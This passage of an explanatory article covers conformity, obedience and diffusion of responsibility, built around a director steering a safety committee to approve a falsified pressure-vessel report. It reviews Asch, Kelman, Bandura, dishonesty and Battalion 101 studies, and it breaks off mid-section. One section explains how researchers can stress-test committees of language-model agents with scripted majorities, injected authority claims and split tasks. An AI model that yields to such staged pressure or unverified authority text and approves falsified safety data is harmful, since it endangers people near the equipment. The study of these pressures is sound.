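# Conformity, obedience and diffusion of responsibility: how groups are steered into wrongdoing, and whether AI agents respond in the same way

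## What do conformity, obedience and diffusion of responsibility mean?

Conformity, obedience and diffusion of responsibility are three ways other people can lead someone to take part in a wrong they would refuse to do alone. Conformity is moving one's stated judgement or behaviour closer to a group's. Obedience is doing what someone in authority orders, which is troubling when the order goes against the person's own judgement or a rule. Diffusion of responsibility is the weakening of each person's sense of duty or blame when several people share a situation or an act. Social psychologists have studied all three since the mid-twentieth century, most famously in Solomon Asch's experiments on majorities and Stanley Milgram's on orders to give electric shocks. More recently, researchers have run similar experiments on groups of AI systems that exchange messages and make decisions together.

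Conformity, obedience and diffusion of responsibility differ in what influences the person. In conformity the pressure comes from equals, and in obedience it comes from a superior. Diffusion of responsibility can occur without pressure from anyone, because the number of people who share the act is enough. Real committees tend to involve all three at once, so it helps to take one case and vary it.

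Suppose a company director wants a six-person safety committee to approve a report falsified to show that a pressure vessel passed a test it had failed. One of the six, an engineer, has seen the original test log and is fairly sure the vessel failed. The director needs the engineer's approval but has no honest argument for it.

### Staging agreement

The director's first option is to stay out of the argument and privately ask three members, before the meeting, to speak early and in favour. In an experiment such people would be confederates, who act on the researcher's instructions while posing as ordinary participants. The engineer then hears three colleagues in a row call the report sound. Only the engineer's impression of what the others think has changed, since nobody has given an order and the test log is the same.

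That might work for two different reasons. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two of the many social factors that, they said, earlier researchers had lumped together as "group" influence. Informational influence leads a person to accept what others say "as evidence about reality". The engineer reasons that three competent people have looked at this, so there may have been a retest, or the engineer may have misread the log. Normative influence leads a person to conform to what others expect. In this case the engineer has no new doubts about the log but does not want to hold up the meeting again. Deutsch and Gerard also counted people's expectations of themselves as normative influence, but later writers mostly use the term more narrowly, for following others to gain acceptance or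 avoid disapproval, without believing them.

The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. People can say something they don't believe in order to match the group. They can also treat an opponent's word as evidence without wanting to agree with the opponent. Likewise, an engineer who dislikes all three colleagues may still wonder whether they are right.

Deutsch and Gerard also predicted when each influence would be strong. They expected normative influence to grow when people feel that they form a group, and to shrink when judgements are anonymous. So the director talks about the team and asks for a show of hands instead of a secret ballot. They expected people who had already committed to a judgement to resist better, so the director makes sure that nobody writes down an opinion before the discussion. They also expected people who doubt their own judgement to be more open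 to both kinds of influence, and people who doubt the others' judgement to be less open to informational influence. The director would therefore benefit if the log were hard to read and the three colleagues sounded certain.

A group may conform even without confederates. If the director asks for objections and moves on after two seconds, six people with private doubts will each see five silent colleagues. Psychologists call the result pluralistic ignorance, in which most members privately reject a norm but wrongly think the others accept it. The norm here would be to sign whatever the director sends down.

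### Public compliance and private acceptance

The engineer may have raised a hand without changing their mind. Psychologists therefore distinguish public compliance, which is outward agreement without belief, from private acceptance, which is a real change of opinion. Conformity through informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, according to *Influencing and Conforming*, a chapter of an open textbook from BCcampus. Someone who conforms only to avoid disapproval may still hold their original opinion.

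The social psychologist Herbert Kelman came to find this pair of categories too coarse. Looking at religious conversion, "brainwashing" and psychotherapy, Kelman saw people whose beliefs had really changed and yet still leaned on outside support. Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, accordingly worked with three processes, which Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, later restated:

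- In compliance, a person accepts influence to get a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. The new behaviour appears only when the influencer can observe it, directly or indirectly.
- In identification, a person accepts influence to keep up a relationship that is part of how they see themselves. The behaviour no longer depends on observation, but it does depend on the relationship being on the person's mind.
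- In internalisation, the new behaviour fits the person's own values, and it tends to appear whenever those values bear on the matter.

The scheme suggests we could find out what happened to the engineer by asking about the pressure vessel first in front of the director, then in private with some reminder of the director, and much later in a setting unrelated to the director or the vessel. An engineer who merely complied would defend the report only the first time. One who identified with the director would defend it the first two times, and one who had internalised the director's view would defend it all three times. Kelman's 1958 test used questionnaires under three similar conditions.

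The word "compliance" can be confusing because it has two meanings. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in the research review *Social Influence*, use it for saying yes to a request, with or without conviction. The phrase "public compliance" is clearer when the meaning is going along outwardly without agreeing privately.

### Invoking rank

Suppose the director now drops the staging and writes to the engineer, "As head of this division, I require your signature by five o'clock." The colleagues' opinions now hardly matter, because the order would stand even if all five were against the report.

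According to *The Milgram Experiment*, a textbook extract, Milgram reserved "conformity" for going along with people of one's own status, who have no special right to direct one's behaviour, and "obedience" for complying with higher authorities in a hierarchy. A military recruit conforms by picking up the other recruits' slang and obeys by carrying out the officers' orders. Pressure from peers can be subtle and may never involve a request, whereas an order is explicit.

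An order also shifts the engineer's attention from whether the vessel passed to whether the director is entitled to demand a signature. Kelman pointed out that a legitimate authority does not, in principle, have to persuade subordinates that an act is preferable, only that it is required. People judge whether the demand is legitimate from penalties for refusal, symbols that remind them of their role in the group, and appeals to shared values. A director can supply any of these by mentioning next year's contracts, by writing "as a member of this company", or by saying that the plant's survival depends on the approval.

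An authority cue is a sign of rank, expertise or permission, whether real or faked. Cialdini and Goldstein separate rank from expertise, because the two influence people in different ways. Suppose the director adds that outside consultants have cleared the vessel. An engineer who signs because the consultants know more about steel is treating their view as evidence, which is informational influence again, whereas one who signs because of the director's rank is obeying. The message can work even if the consultants don't exist, as long as the engineer believes they do.

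Orders also let people shift blame to an authority. The psychologist Albert Bandura called this "displacement of responsibility": people see their actions as dictated by the authority, so they don't reproach themselves. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) adds that good functionaries feel a strong duty to their superiors but no personal responsibility for the harm. They can therefore be careful workers even while doing wrong. The engineer, for example, may still check the falsified report for spelling mistakes.

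### Splitting the approval into six signatures

Displacement shifts responsibility up to a superior, whereas diffusion spreads it among several people, who may all have the same rank. The director can bring about diffusion by replacing the single line marked "approved" on a form with six narrower statements, each signed by a different member. One member confirms that the data file is complete, another that the calculations follow the standard, and another that the document is the current version. The engineer confirms that someone calibrated the instruments. All six statements may be true, but nobody has signed a statement that the vessel passed.

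Bandura described three arrangements that have this effect, and the form uses all three. Division of labour shifts people's attention from the meaning of what they are doing to the details of their own task. Group decision-making makes everyone responsible, so no one really feels responsible. Collective action lets each person blame any harm largely on the others. This attitude is common enough that psychologists have written questionnaire items about it. Respondents to the *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement Scale*, posted by the Chinese University of Hong Kong, rate how far they agree that it is unfair to blame any one member when a group decides together to do something harmful.

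The idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from research on emergencies. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, wanted to explain why people may fail to help a victim when they know that others are also watching. They proposed that the duty to help no longer falls on anyone in particular, that potential blame is shared too, and that onlookers who cannot see one another's reactions may assume that somebody has already acted. All three explanations also apply to the committee, although signing is an act and failing to help is an omission. Its members may assume that someone else has checked the log.

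A member can feel less responsible without having less power over the result. Pivotality is the chance that one member's choice decides the group's outcome, and it depends on the committee's rules. Suppose each of the other five members will approve with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. If approval takes four votes out of six, the engineer's vote matters only when exactly three of the five approve, which has probability 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1², or about 0.07. If approval takes all six signatures, the engineer's choice matters whenever the other five sign, which has probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The six-signature form therefore gives every member a veto while encouraging each of them to feel that someone else is responsible for the approval. A director who wanted to make the engineer's refusal ineffective, rather than just unlikely, would do better with a majority vote.

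### When steering becomes manipulation

Directors seek agreement, give orders and divide up work every day, and there is usually nothing wrong with that. Cialdini and Goldstein remark that most organisations would stop running efficiently without a norm of deferring to authority. Whether these influences are manipulative must therefore depend on how the director brings them about.

A manipulator steers others by creating false impressions or exploiting weaknesses instead of giving honest reasons. This is close to the philosopher Joel Rudinow's definition, one of several in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018). Some philosophers define manipulation as hidden influence. That fits the staged meeting, which fails as soon as the engineer learns about the three private conversations, but it misses open peer pressure, where the target knows what is going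 on. Defining manipulation as trickery leaves the same gap, and defining it as pressure short of coercion leaves out deception that involves no pressure. Rudinow's definition covers more cases because it includes both deception and playing on a weakness, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common. That drawback seems acceptable here, since the director is likely to combine them. For example, the director could use a false belief to put pressure on the engineer by saying that the others will be furious at a refusal, when in truth they would shrug.

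By this standard, each of the director's methods has an honest counterpart. The members could read the log and speak without prior arrangement. The director could give an order that falls within the job, state the real reasons and leave room for refusal. Six people could sign because each had checked the whole report. Most philosophers would call a credible threat of dismissal coercion rather than manipulation if it were severe enough. A director who staged agreement around an accurate report would still be manipulating the committee, though with less harm. A committee can also go wrong without a manipulator, through an awkward silence or a badly designed form.

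Some people are more inclined to use such methods than others, and psychologists measure this inclination on a scale. Machiavellianism is a personality trait that combines cynicism about other people, strategic calculation and a readiness to deceive or exploit them for one's own ends. Psychopathy involves callousness, shallow emotion and little remorse, often with impulsive or antisocial behaviour.

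### A committee of language models

A large language model, such as the ones behind chatbots, is a program that has learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. A language-model agent is such a model acting in a role, often with tools and with messages from other agents. A developer writes the role as an instruction, such as "you are the safety engineer on a review committee". The surrounding software gives the model this instruction and documents to read, carries out the actions it selects, such as opening a file or sending a message, and returns the results to it as text. Six agents may be six different models or six copies of one model with different instructions.

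Developers combine agents in several standard ways. In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and then answer again, for a fixed number of rounds or until they agree. In majority voting, each agent gives an answer and a simple program picks the most common one; the agents may or may not see the other answers beforehand. In other systems, a coordinator agent divides a task into parts, assigns them to other agents and combines their results. Debate and voting are meant to catch errors that a single agent would make, while coordinators let a group of agents handle jobs too large for one.

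The director's methods are easy to reproduce in these arrangements. A researcher can script three agents to approve the falsified report before a fourth answers, put "the director has authorised this" into a message, or have a coordinator give each agent one line of the form. In each case the influence reaches the agent as text, and the claim about who sent a message may also be only text.

Some of these definitions are easier to apply to AI agents than others. Conformity and obedience are patterns of behaviour, so a researcher can look for them in a language model without settling what, if anything, the model wants or feels. Normative influence and diffusion of responsibility are harder to apply, because the first involves a wish for acceptance and the second a sense of duty. An agent that switches to the majority's answer has conformed, but the switch alone is not evidence of a wish to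 fit in. Kelman's method of asking again later is also harder to use with a language model. Unless the software saves some record of the meeting, a model that starts a new conversation has no trace of it and will probably return to its first answer, whether or not the other agents had persuaded it.

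## How often do people agree with a majority that is plainly wrong?

Solomon Asch tested how people respond to a majority that is plainly wrong by asking students to compare the lengths of lines, a task that left almost no room for mistakes. When everyone else in the room gave the same wrong answer, the students also answered wrongly a little over a third of the time. Most of their answers were still correct, and psychologists disagree about whether the wrong answers or the correct ones matter more.

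### The line experiment

Asch (1956) described the full procedure in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*. A student who was in on the plan invited another student to a vision experiment that was one person short. The newcomer found seven to nine students waiting, all confederates who had rehearsed their part. They left the second-to-last seat free so that the newcomer would hear all but one of them before answering.

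The experimenter then displayed two cards, one with a single vertical line and the other with three numbered lines, one of which was as long as the single line. Each person in turn had to call out the number of the matching line. Everybody answered correctly in the first two rounds. In the third, the confederates all matched a 3-inch line with one of 3¾ inches.

The confederates all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. Asch called these 12 the critical trials. Their errors ranged from ¾ inch to 1¾ inches. They spoke firmly but did not argue, stare or act surprised when the subject disagreed, and the experimenter wrote down every answer without comment. Afterwards the experimenter interviewed each subject and explained the deception. Asch left out the few who had definitely seen through it.

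The 123 subjects were white male students from three American colleges. They gave wrong answers on 36.8 per cent of the critical trials. A control group of 37 students judged the same lines and wrote down their answers without hearing anyone else's. They were wrong 0.7 per cent of the time. Some textbooks give Asch's main result as 32 per cent. That figure probably comes from an earlier report, *Effects of group pressure upon the modification and distortion of judgments* (1951), in which 68 per cent of the answers were correct.

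Subjects varied widely around the average. Twenty-nine never gave in, and six gave in on all 12 critical trials. By the counts in Asch's table, the 35 subjects who erred eight or more times produced 62 per cent of all the errors. More than half of the subjects erred three times or fewer.

People also settled early on a way of responding. Of those who ever gave in, more than half had done so by the second critical trial, and only 7 per cent first did so in the second half of the session. When Asch tripled the number of critical trials for another 19 subjects, nobody who held out for the first eight trials gave in later. This might be because some people are more independent than others, or because people feel bound by whatever they did first. Asch could not tell which from a single session, but he suspected that character mattered a good deal.

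### Size, unanimity and allies

Asch then varied the size of the majority. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), his article for *Scientific American*, reports that a single confederate who contradicted the subject made almost no difference. Subjects erred on 13.6 per cent of critical trials with two confederates and on 31.8 per cent with three. Larger majorities, of up to 15, added little. One possible reason is that many subjects suspected the others of copying the first speaker, so additional matching answers gave them little new evidence.

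Unanimity mattered much more. Asch gave some subjects a partner, who was either another uninformed student or a confederate told to answer correctly. Errors fell to a quarter of their usual rate. The subjects felt warmly towards the partner but denied that the partner had made them more independent.

A partner could help by confirming the right answer, or just by disagreeing with the majority. To separate these effects, Asch had one confederate give a wrong answer that differed from the majority's. When this dissenter chose a line closer to the truth than the majority's, the majority's effect fell by about a third. When the dissenter chose a line even further from the truth, errors fell to 9 per cent, about as low as with an accurate partner. So the dissenter did not have to be right, or even nearly right, to help. The dissent may have helped by showing that people in the room could misjudge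 the lines, or because the subject was no longer the only one disagreeing with the majority. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

In one version of Asch's experiment, a partner answered correctly for six trials and then joined the majority. During those six trials, 18 of 27 subjects never went along with the majority. After the partner switched, errors jumped to roughly the level Asch saw when the majority was unanimous throughout. He had expected the earlier support to help subjects keep resisting, and wondered whether the desertion itself had caused the increase. In another version the partner left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, and errors rose again, but less sharply.

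People were less likely to agree with the majority when its error was larger. Asch tested this on 18 people with a simpler task, in which they said whether one line was longer than, shorter than or equal to another. In trials where the majority answered wrongly, they erred 57 per cent of the time when the lines differed by a quarter of an inch, and 26 per cent when they differed by three-quarters. Asch hoped to find an error so glaring that everyone would reject it, but a few people still agreed with the majority when the difference was seven inches.

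Telling people that their answers would be checked had no visible effect. Asch told 11 subjects that the experimenter would measure the lines with a ruler at the end and show everyone who had been right. They erred on 36.7 per cent of critical trials, almost exactly the original rate. Several of Asch's other variations also had 11 subjects or fewer, so small differences between their error rates mean little.

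### Do people still conform as much?

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 studies from 17 countries that used Asch's line task or a close variant. They found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. They also found that conformity was higher in more collectivist countries, where people put the group further ahead of the individual. This held for each of the three surveys they used to measure collectivism.

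The evidence for the cultural difference is weaker than the number of studies suggests. *Conformity*, a teaching chapter by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, reports that 116 of the 133 studies came from the United States and Europe, which leaves 17 for the rest of the world. The revision site Save My Exams lists an effect in Fiji more than four times as large as the one in France, but the Fijian figure can be based on only a few studies.

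The most thorough recent replication is Franzen and Mader's *The power of social influence* (2023), which recruited 210 people on the campus of the University of Bern, Switzerland, and analysed the answers of 202. Each subject sat fifth in a row of six, with five confederates. The confederates gave wrong answers on six of the ten line tasks. On those six, 33 per cent of subjects' answers were wrong, close to Asch's rate. FORRT's *Studies of independence and conformity*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a similar rate of 35.4 per cent in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

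The Swiss result doesn't show that conformity has stayed the same since the 1950s. It can't refute a decline in the United States, and 44 strict replications in Bond and Smith's collection had an average error rate of only 25 per cent, as Franzen and Mader themselves point out. The Swiss lines were also harder to judge. Franzen and Mader made the differences in length small on six of the ten tasks, and Asch had already shown that small differences produce more errors. The error rate ranged from 10 per cent on one critical trial to 47 per cent on another. Neither Swiss group judged the lines without confederates, so some of the errors on the harder lines may have been honest mistakes.

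#### Paying for correct answers

Asch's subjects had nothing to lose by answering wrongly, so Franzen and Mader tested whether a reward for correct answers would reduce conformity. They randomly chose about half of their subjects to receive one Swiss franc for each line they judged correctly, on top of 20 francs for taking part. These subjects made an average of 1.47 errors in six critical trials (25 per cent), against 1.97 for those who were not paid for correct answers. The majority still had considerable influence, but a franc is a small reward, and a larger one might have reduced that influence further.

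Other experiments with payment have given mixed results. Franzen and Mader describe one in which people identified suspects after hearing two confederates give a wrong answer. Money cut conformity by about half when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. In an online quiz with 391 participants, payment made people choose the most popular answer more often. These results are broadly compatible, because payment gives people a reason to be accurate. On an easy task that means relying on what they see, but on a hard one the best policy may be to copy the others.

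#### Political opinions

After judging the lines, the same groups answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics, such as whether trade unions should have more power. Franzen and Mader randomly varied the confederates' answers. On the union question, 72 per cent of subjects said yes when the confederates said yes, and 29 per cent did when the confederates said no. The average gap across the five questions was 38 percentage points.

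Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38 per cent and put it beside the 33 per cent for lines. The two figures measure different things, because the 33 per cent is a share of wrong answers, while the 38 points are the difference between two groups that the confederates pushed in opposite directions. No group answered the questions without first hearing a majority. If both majorities had equal influence, each swayed about 19 per cent of the subjects. That is still a lot for a few strangers who gave no arguments, but the questions were moderate and many subjects had perhaps never thought about them.

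#### Personality

If Asch was right about character, personality tests should pick out the people who give in. Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Only openness had a clear link with conformity in the sample as a whole, with more open people conforming less. Even that result needs repeating, because the questionnaire had only two questions for each of the five traits.

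This makes it harder to attribute the consistency of Asch's subjects to general strength of character. The other explanation, that people stick to the course they first took, remains possible. Better tests might still find a trait that matters.

### Did Asch show conformity or independence?

Jetten and Hornsey (2014), in *The line between conformity and resistance*, argue that textbooks have reversed the meaning of Asch's results. They say subjects dissented about twice as often as they conformed (about 1.7 times as often in the 1956 figures), so it is odd that psychologists remember the work as "the conformity studies". They quote the psychologist Serge Moscovici, who described the results as a dramatic case of "blindly going along with the group". A Macmillan textbook gives a milder version, in which many subjects felt anxious and went along to avoid sticking out.

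In the 1956 report, Asch wrote that the majority's influence was considerable but not "the strongest force at work", because most answers matched the actual lengths of the lines. He had begun the research partly because he doubted earlier experiments, which seemed to show that people would adopt almost any opinion if a group or an expert appeared to hold it.

Jetten and Hornsey add that the experiment was almost designed to produce conformity, because disagreeing was immediately embarrassing, while giving the wrong answer betrayed nothing the subject cared about. That is a fair point, but other parts of the design made disagreeing easier. The right answer was in plain view, and the confederates offered no arguments or threats. People have less support for their own judgment when they have to rely on an unclear document and their colleagues argue against them.

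Jetten and Hornsey are right that "blind" is the wrong word. Subjects squinted, tilted their heads and tried out one theory after another to explain the disagreement. But counting dissents against conforming answers understates the majority's effect. People were wrong 0.7 per cent of the time when they judged alone and 36.8 per cent of the time when they faced a false majority, so the majority caused nearly all the errors. That rise measures how much damage a false majority can do, while the 63 per cent of correct answers is more useful for judging whether people simply follow the group. Asch took both seriously, and found it worrying that intelligent young people would "call white black".

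### Were the subjects persuaded?

A subject who gave the wrong answer may have believed it or may only have wanted to avoid standing out. Asch had two ways of finding out which, but neither is conclusive.

The first was to let people answer in writing. Fourteen subjects arrived to find the experiment apparently under way, and the experimenter invited them to sit with the group and write down their answers while the others called theirs out. Errors fell to 12.5 per cent. If writing removed only the fear of disagreeing aloud, that fear accounted for about two-thirds of the majority's effect. This fits Deutsch and Gerard's prediction that normative influence weakens when answers are anonymous.

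Persuasion does not account for all of the remaining third, however. All but one of the writers assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's, so they may still have worried about looking foolish. As latecomers on the sidelines, they were also less a part of the group than the original subjects were. With only 14 people, the true rate could easily be several points higher or lower. The experiment still supports the rougher conclusion that a good deal of the agreement was for the benefit of the others in the room.

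Asch also asked the subjects about their wrong answers. Some said that they had known the right answer and hidden it. One, who erred ten times, explained, "It takes a lot of nerve to go in opposition to them." Others usually still saw the lines correctly but had decided that so many people could not be wrong. "Often mine still looked best, but I figured they were right," said another subject with ten errors. A very few insisted that they had reported exactly what they saw. Asch thought the most compelling reason for going along was probably the dread of seeming different, and so perhaps defective.

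Some subjects became convinced that the majority was right but still reported what they saw, because the experimenter had asked them to. A subject's answers therefore did not reliably show whether the majority had persuaded them.

The interviews have their own weakness, because people often describe their own conformity inaccurately. Subjects who had given in ten times often remembered only one or two occasions. The 58 whom Asch asked left out four occasions on average. Saying "I thought they were right" is also more comfortable than saying "I was afraid of looking odd", so the interviews may exaggerate how many people the majority convinced.

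Asch came close to Kelman's method of asking again without the group. During the interview, the experimenter showed some of the same cards to the participants who had yielded more often, and this time they judged every one correctly. But the experimenter had already revealed the trick, so even someone who had sincerely trusted the majority would have changed their answer.

### What this means for a manufactured majority

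These experiments suggest how the director from the safety committee could pressure the engineer into agreeing. Three colleagues who speak before the engineer are enough. A fourth and fifth would add little pressure and make the secret more likely to leak. It matters much more that all the colleagues give the same answer. The director would be more likely to succeed by asking for opinions aloud and claiming that the vessel narrowly passed, since people give in more readily to a small falsehood than to a large one.

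Asch's confederates don't seem to have needed a record of correct answers to influence subjects. Asch had included rounds in which they answered correctly, to make the majority look trustworthy. When he varied the number of these rounds, subjects erred on 53 per cent of critical trials when there were almost none and on 26 per cent when there were many. The difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that the correct answers made the false ones more effective. We need separate evidence on whether people follow a majority as readily into something they believe is morally wrong, because a mistake about a line harms nobody.

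A general warning about group pressure would probably do little to protect the engineer, judging by the failure of the ruler. Written answers are better, especially if everyone writes before anyone speaks. Many of Asch's subjects deliberately settled on an answer before the first confederate spoke, and Asch had the impression that this helped them resist the majority.

The simplest protection is one other person who openly disagrees. That person doesn't need to have read the log or even have the right objection, but has to keep disagreeing. If a colleague supports the engineer for half the meeting and then signs, the engineer may be as exposed to group pressure as if nobody else had objected.

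## Do people follow a majority into acts they believe are wrong?

People sometimes follow others into acts they believe are wrong, but it is hard to say how often group pressure is the reason. Asch's subjects gained nothing by naming the wrong line, and they harmed nobody. But someone who joins in real wrongdoing may want the money or think the act is justified, and would then have done the same alone. To count as evidence of conformity, an experiment has to show that people behave differently when others are involved, and that neither gain nor belief explains the difference.

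### Moral questions in place of lines

In 2012, Kundu and Cummins kept Asch's procedure but replaced the lines with moral dilemmas. Participants judged the dilemmas either alone or among confederates, who usually gave the opposite of the common answer. Participants found normally unacceptable acts more permissible when the confederates approved of them, and normally acceptable acts less permissible when the confederates objected.

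Paruzel-Czachura and Wojciechowska ran a similar experiment with 120 people over Zoom. They used sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether it is right to harm one person to save others. Some participants answered in a virtual room with confederates posing as strangers, and the rest answered alone. The confederates swayed people's answers on half of the dilemmas, and the effect also appeared when all the dilemmas were combined.

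Neither experiment shows people acting against their conscience. Philosophers write sacrificial dilemmas to be difficult, so learning that several other people accept the sacrifice is a fair reason to think again. Changing an answer for that reason would be informational influence, and the person might sincerely hold the new view.

Clearer moral rules seem to reduce conformity slightly. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2016) asked 132 preschoolers, averaging just under four years old, to judge moral violations, breaches of social convention and the lengths of lines. The children judged each kind once independently and once after watching two peers who consistently gave wrong answers. They conformed on all three tasks, but most strongly on the conventions. Adults are also sometimes less likely to conform when their attitude has a strong moral basis. However, a person who calls an act acceptable may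 not be willing to do it.

### Lying with a partner

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, gave pairs of students in Germany a chance to earn money by lying. Player A rolled a die in private and typed in the result. Player B saw A's number, rolled another die in private and typed in a second result, which A then saw. If the two numbers matched, each player earned that number in euros; otherwise, neither earned anything. Each pair played 20 rounds, and nobody could check the rolls.

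Two honest players would match in 16.7 per cent of rounds, but the 20 pairs reported a match in 81.5 per cent. B's lies produced the extra matches. A also lied, reporting an average of 5.02 when honest rolls average 3.5, which raised the value of a match.

Greed could explain all of this, so Weisel and Shalvi varied who stood to gain. They also had some people play both roles alone.

| Arrangement | Average matches in 20 rounds | Share of rounds |
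|---|---|---|
| Honest reports (expected) | 3.3 | 16.7% |
| B earns €1 whether or not the numbers match | 8.3 | 41.5% |
| One person rolls and reports twice | 11.0 | 55% |
| B earns €1 for any match | 12.2 | 61% |
| B earns €6 for any match | 15.3 | 76.5% |
| Both earn the matching number | 16.3 | 81.5% |

If we assume that nobody hid a genuine match, we can estimate that B invented one after about 78 per cent of non-matching rolls in the main version. People playing alone did so after about 46 per cent, and a B with nothing to gain after about 30 per cent. Money was a strong motive, but people lied considerably more with a partner than alone for the same personal reward.

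When player A received a fixed €1 and only B could profit from a match, the number of matches fell about as much as when B's pay was fixed. B lied less when the lie no longer benefited both players, which looks more like loyalty to a partner than fear of disapproval. People may also lie more easily in pairs because they share the blame.

One player's dishonesty also seems to have encouraged the other's. Five of the 20 A players reported a six in every round, and all five of their partners reported a match every time. Only five of the other 15 B players did so. The extra money B could make by matching sixes is probably not the main explanation, because guaranteeing B €6 for any match did not increase the number of matches. Neither did doubling all the payments when Weisel and Shalvi repeated the experiment in Britain. The British pairs showed a similar pattern, as 5 of the 7 B players whose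 partners always reported a six reported a match every time, compared with 7 of the other 33.

These numbers are small, and A and B could influence each other. In one pair, A reported a four for the sixth time in a row and B answered with a six, apparently to suggest that they could both earn more. A cleaner test would give B a fixed wage and a scripted partner who was visibly dishonest for some B players and honest for others. The British experiment came close to this by accident, but only one A player in the fixed-wage version reported a six every time.

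*Collaborative Dishonesty* (2021), a meta-analysis by Leib, Köbis and colleagues, combined research of this kind, covering 87,771 decisions by 10,923 participants in 21 tasks. In an article for *Scientific American*, Leib described dishonesty within groups as contagious, and reported that groups are more honest when they believe their lies harm others. The second finding limits how far we can generalise from the dice results, because the students were taking a few euros from a research budget, whereas the engineer on the safety committee would put people near the pressure vessel at risk.

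An overall average across such varied tasks would mean little. *Meaningless Means #3* (Joe, Leif and Uri, 2023), a post on the statistics blog Data Colada, makes this objection to a different meta-analysis of dishonesty and points out that even simple coin-flipping experiments can differ greatly. Comparisons within one experiment, such as between pairs and individuals, are safer.

### Norms that few people privately support

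In the die-rolling game, each player could see that the other was willing to cheat. In larger groups, people often have to guess what others think, and they can all wrongly assume that the rest approve, which is called pluralistic ignorance.

In a 1993 study of drinking among college students, Prentice and Miller found that most students were less comfortable with heavy drinking than they believed other students were. A student who feels uneasy about the drinking at a party sees others drinking and apparently enjoying it, so the student hides the unease and drinks too. That student then seems to the others to approve of the drinking.

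If the mistaken belief helps sustain the drinking, correcting it should reduce the drinking. Schroeder and Prentice (1998), in *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, tested this on new students. Some discussed pluralistic ignorance, and others discussed how to make decisions when offered a drink. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second. Both groups had talked about alcohol, so a general warning does not explain the difference, though the students may not have reported their drinking accurately.

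#### Punishing people one agrees with

Some unpopular norms last because members punish anyone who breaks them, whereas a norm that rests only on a mistake about what others think should collapse once people find out the truth. The punishers may include people who dislike the norm themselves. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) suggest in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* that people who have conformed only to fit in worry that others will see through them, so they criticise dissenters to look sincere.

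They tested this with a wine tasting. Students tasted three samples of non-alcoholic wine. Two were identical, and the third contained vinegar. Each student saw ratings supposedly from four other tasters, who all praised one of the identical wines and ranked the other below even the vinegary one. After the student rated the wines, a fifth simulated taster gave the identical wines the same high grade. Just over half of the 51 students with usable results went along with the majority to some extent, rating the wine it had praised above the identical one.

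The students then graded one another's ability to judge wine. Half expected everyone to see their grades, and half believed the grades were anonymous. Students who had gone along with the majority graded the dissenter below the majority when their grades were public, but higher when their grades were private. Students who had not gone along favoured the dissenter in both cases.

This comparison separates belief from the wish to look loyal. If the conforming students had been persuaded that the second wine was worse, they should also have marked the dissenter down in private. Nobody had told them to punish dissent, and they gave their grades before seeing anyone else's. However, the sample was small, and a poor grade for wine tasting is a very mild punishment. Willer and colleagues found the same behaviour in a second experiment, in which people evaluated an academic text.

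This works only if onlookers take the criticism at face value. A third experiment by Willer and colleagues suggests that they do, because observers saw people who enforced a norm as sincere supporters of it. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan write in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that, if the argument is right, groups will keep enforcing a norm as long as they have insecure members who feel they must prove themselves.

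#### How a few supporters can be enough

Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) built a computer model called the Emperor's Dilemma, after the story in which everyone praises a naked emperor's clothes. Each simulated person decides whether to follow a norm and whether to pressure others to follow it. Most would prefer that nobody did either, but once everyone else is doing both, each is better off joining in. In the model, a very small fraction of people who truly believed in the norm could set off a wave of conformity and enforcement without changing anyone's private opinion.

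A few sincere supporters can make a group appear to favour an act that most of its members think is wrong. Suppose that 3 of 20 engineers think it is fine to backdate test records, while the other 17 object but say nothing. Actual support is 15 per cent, but anyone listening to the discussion hears three people in favour and none against. If two of the 17 then backdate a record to avoid an argument, and mock a colleague for being fussy, the colleague sees five supporters and cannot tell which of them are sincere.

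A manipulator could spread the practice just by keeping the three supporters talking and preventing a secret ballot, without persuading any of the other 15. A secret ballot would show how many people actually support the practice without anyone having to object first.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

It would be unethical to test experimentally whether group pressure can make people kill. The best-known historical evidence comes from Reserve Police Battalion 101, a German unit of nearly 500 men that murdered Jews in occupied Poland. Most of the men were middle-aged reservists from Hamburg. In *One Day in Jozefow*, the historian Browning (1991) reconstructed the unit's first massacre from the post-war interrogations of 210 former members.

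On 13 July 1942, at the village of Józefów, the battalion's commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told his men that they were to round up the village's roughly 1,800 Jews, send the young men to a labour camp and shoot the rest, about 1,500 women, children and old people. Trapp was in tears. He then said that any of the older men who did not feel up to it could step out.

One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp told the captain to be quiet, and another ten or twelve men stepped forward too. Together they made up 2 or 3 per cent of the battalion.

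That figure probably understates how many wanted to refuse. The men had learned of the massacre only moments before, Trapp had made the offer to the older ones, and some later claimed they had not heard it. Others asked to stop during the day, missed their victims on purpose or stayed near the trucks to avoid shooting. Even so, Browning estimates in *Ordinary Men* (first published in 1992) that at least 80 per cent of the men became killers.

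Fear of severe punishment does not explain this. Those who refused could mostly avoid later shootings, although officers gave one of them extra guard duty and denied him promotion. A lieutenant who openly refused to take part got a transfer back to Hamburg and was later promoted.

#### Pressure from comrades

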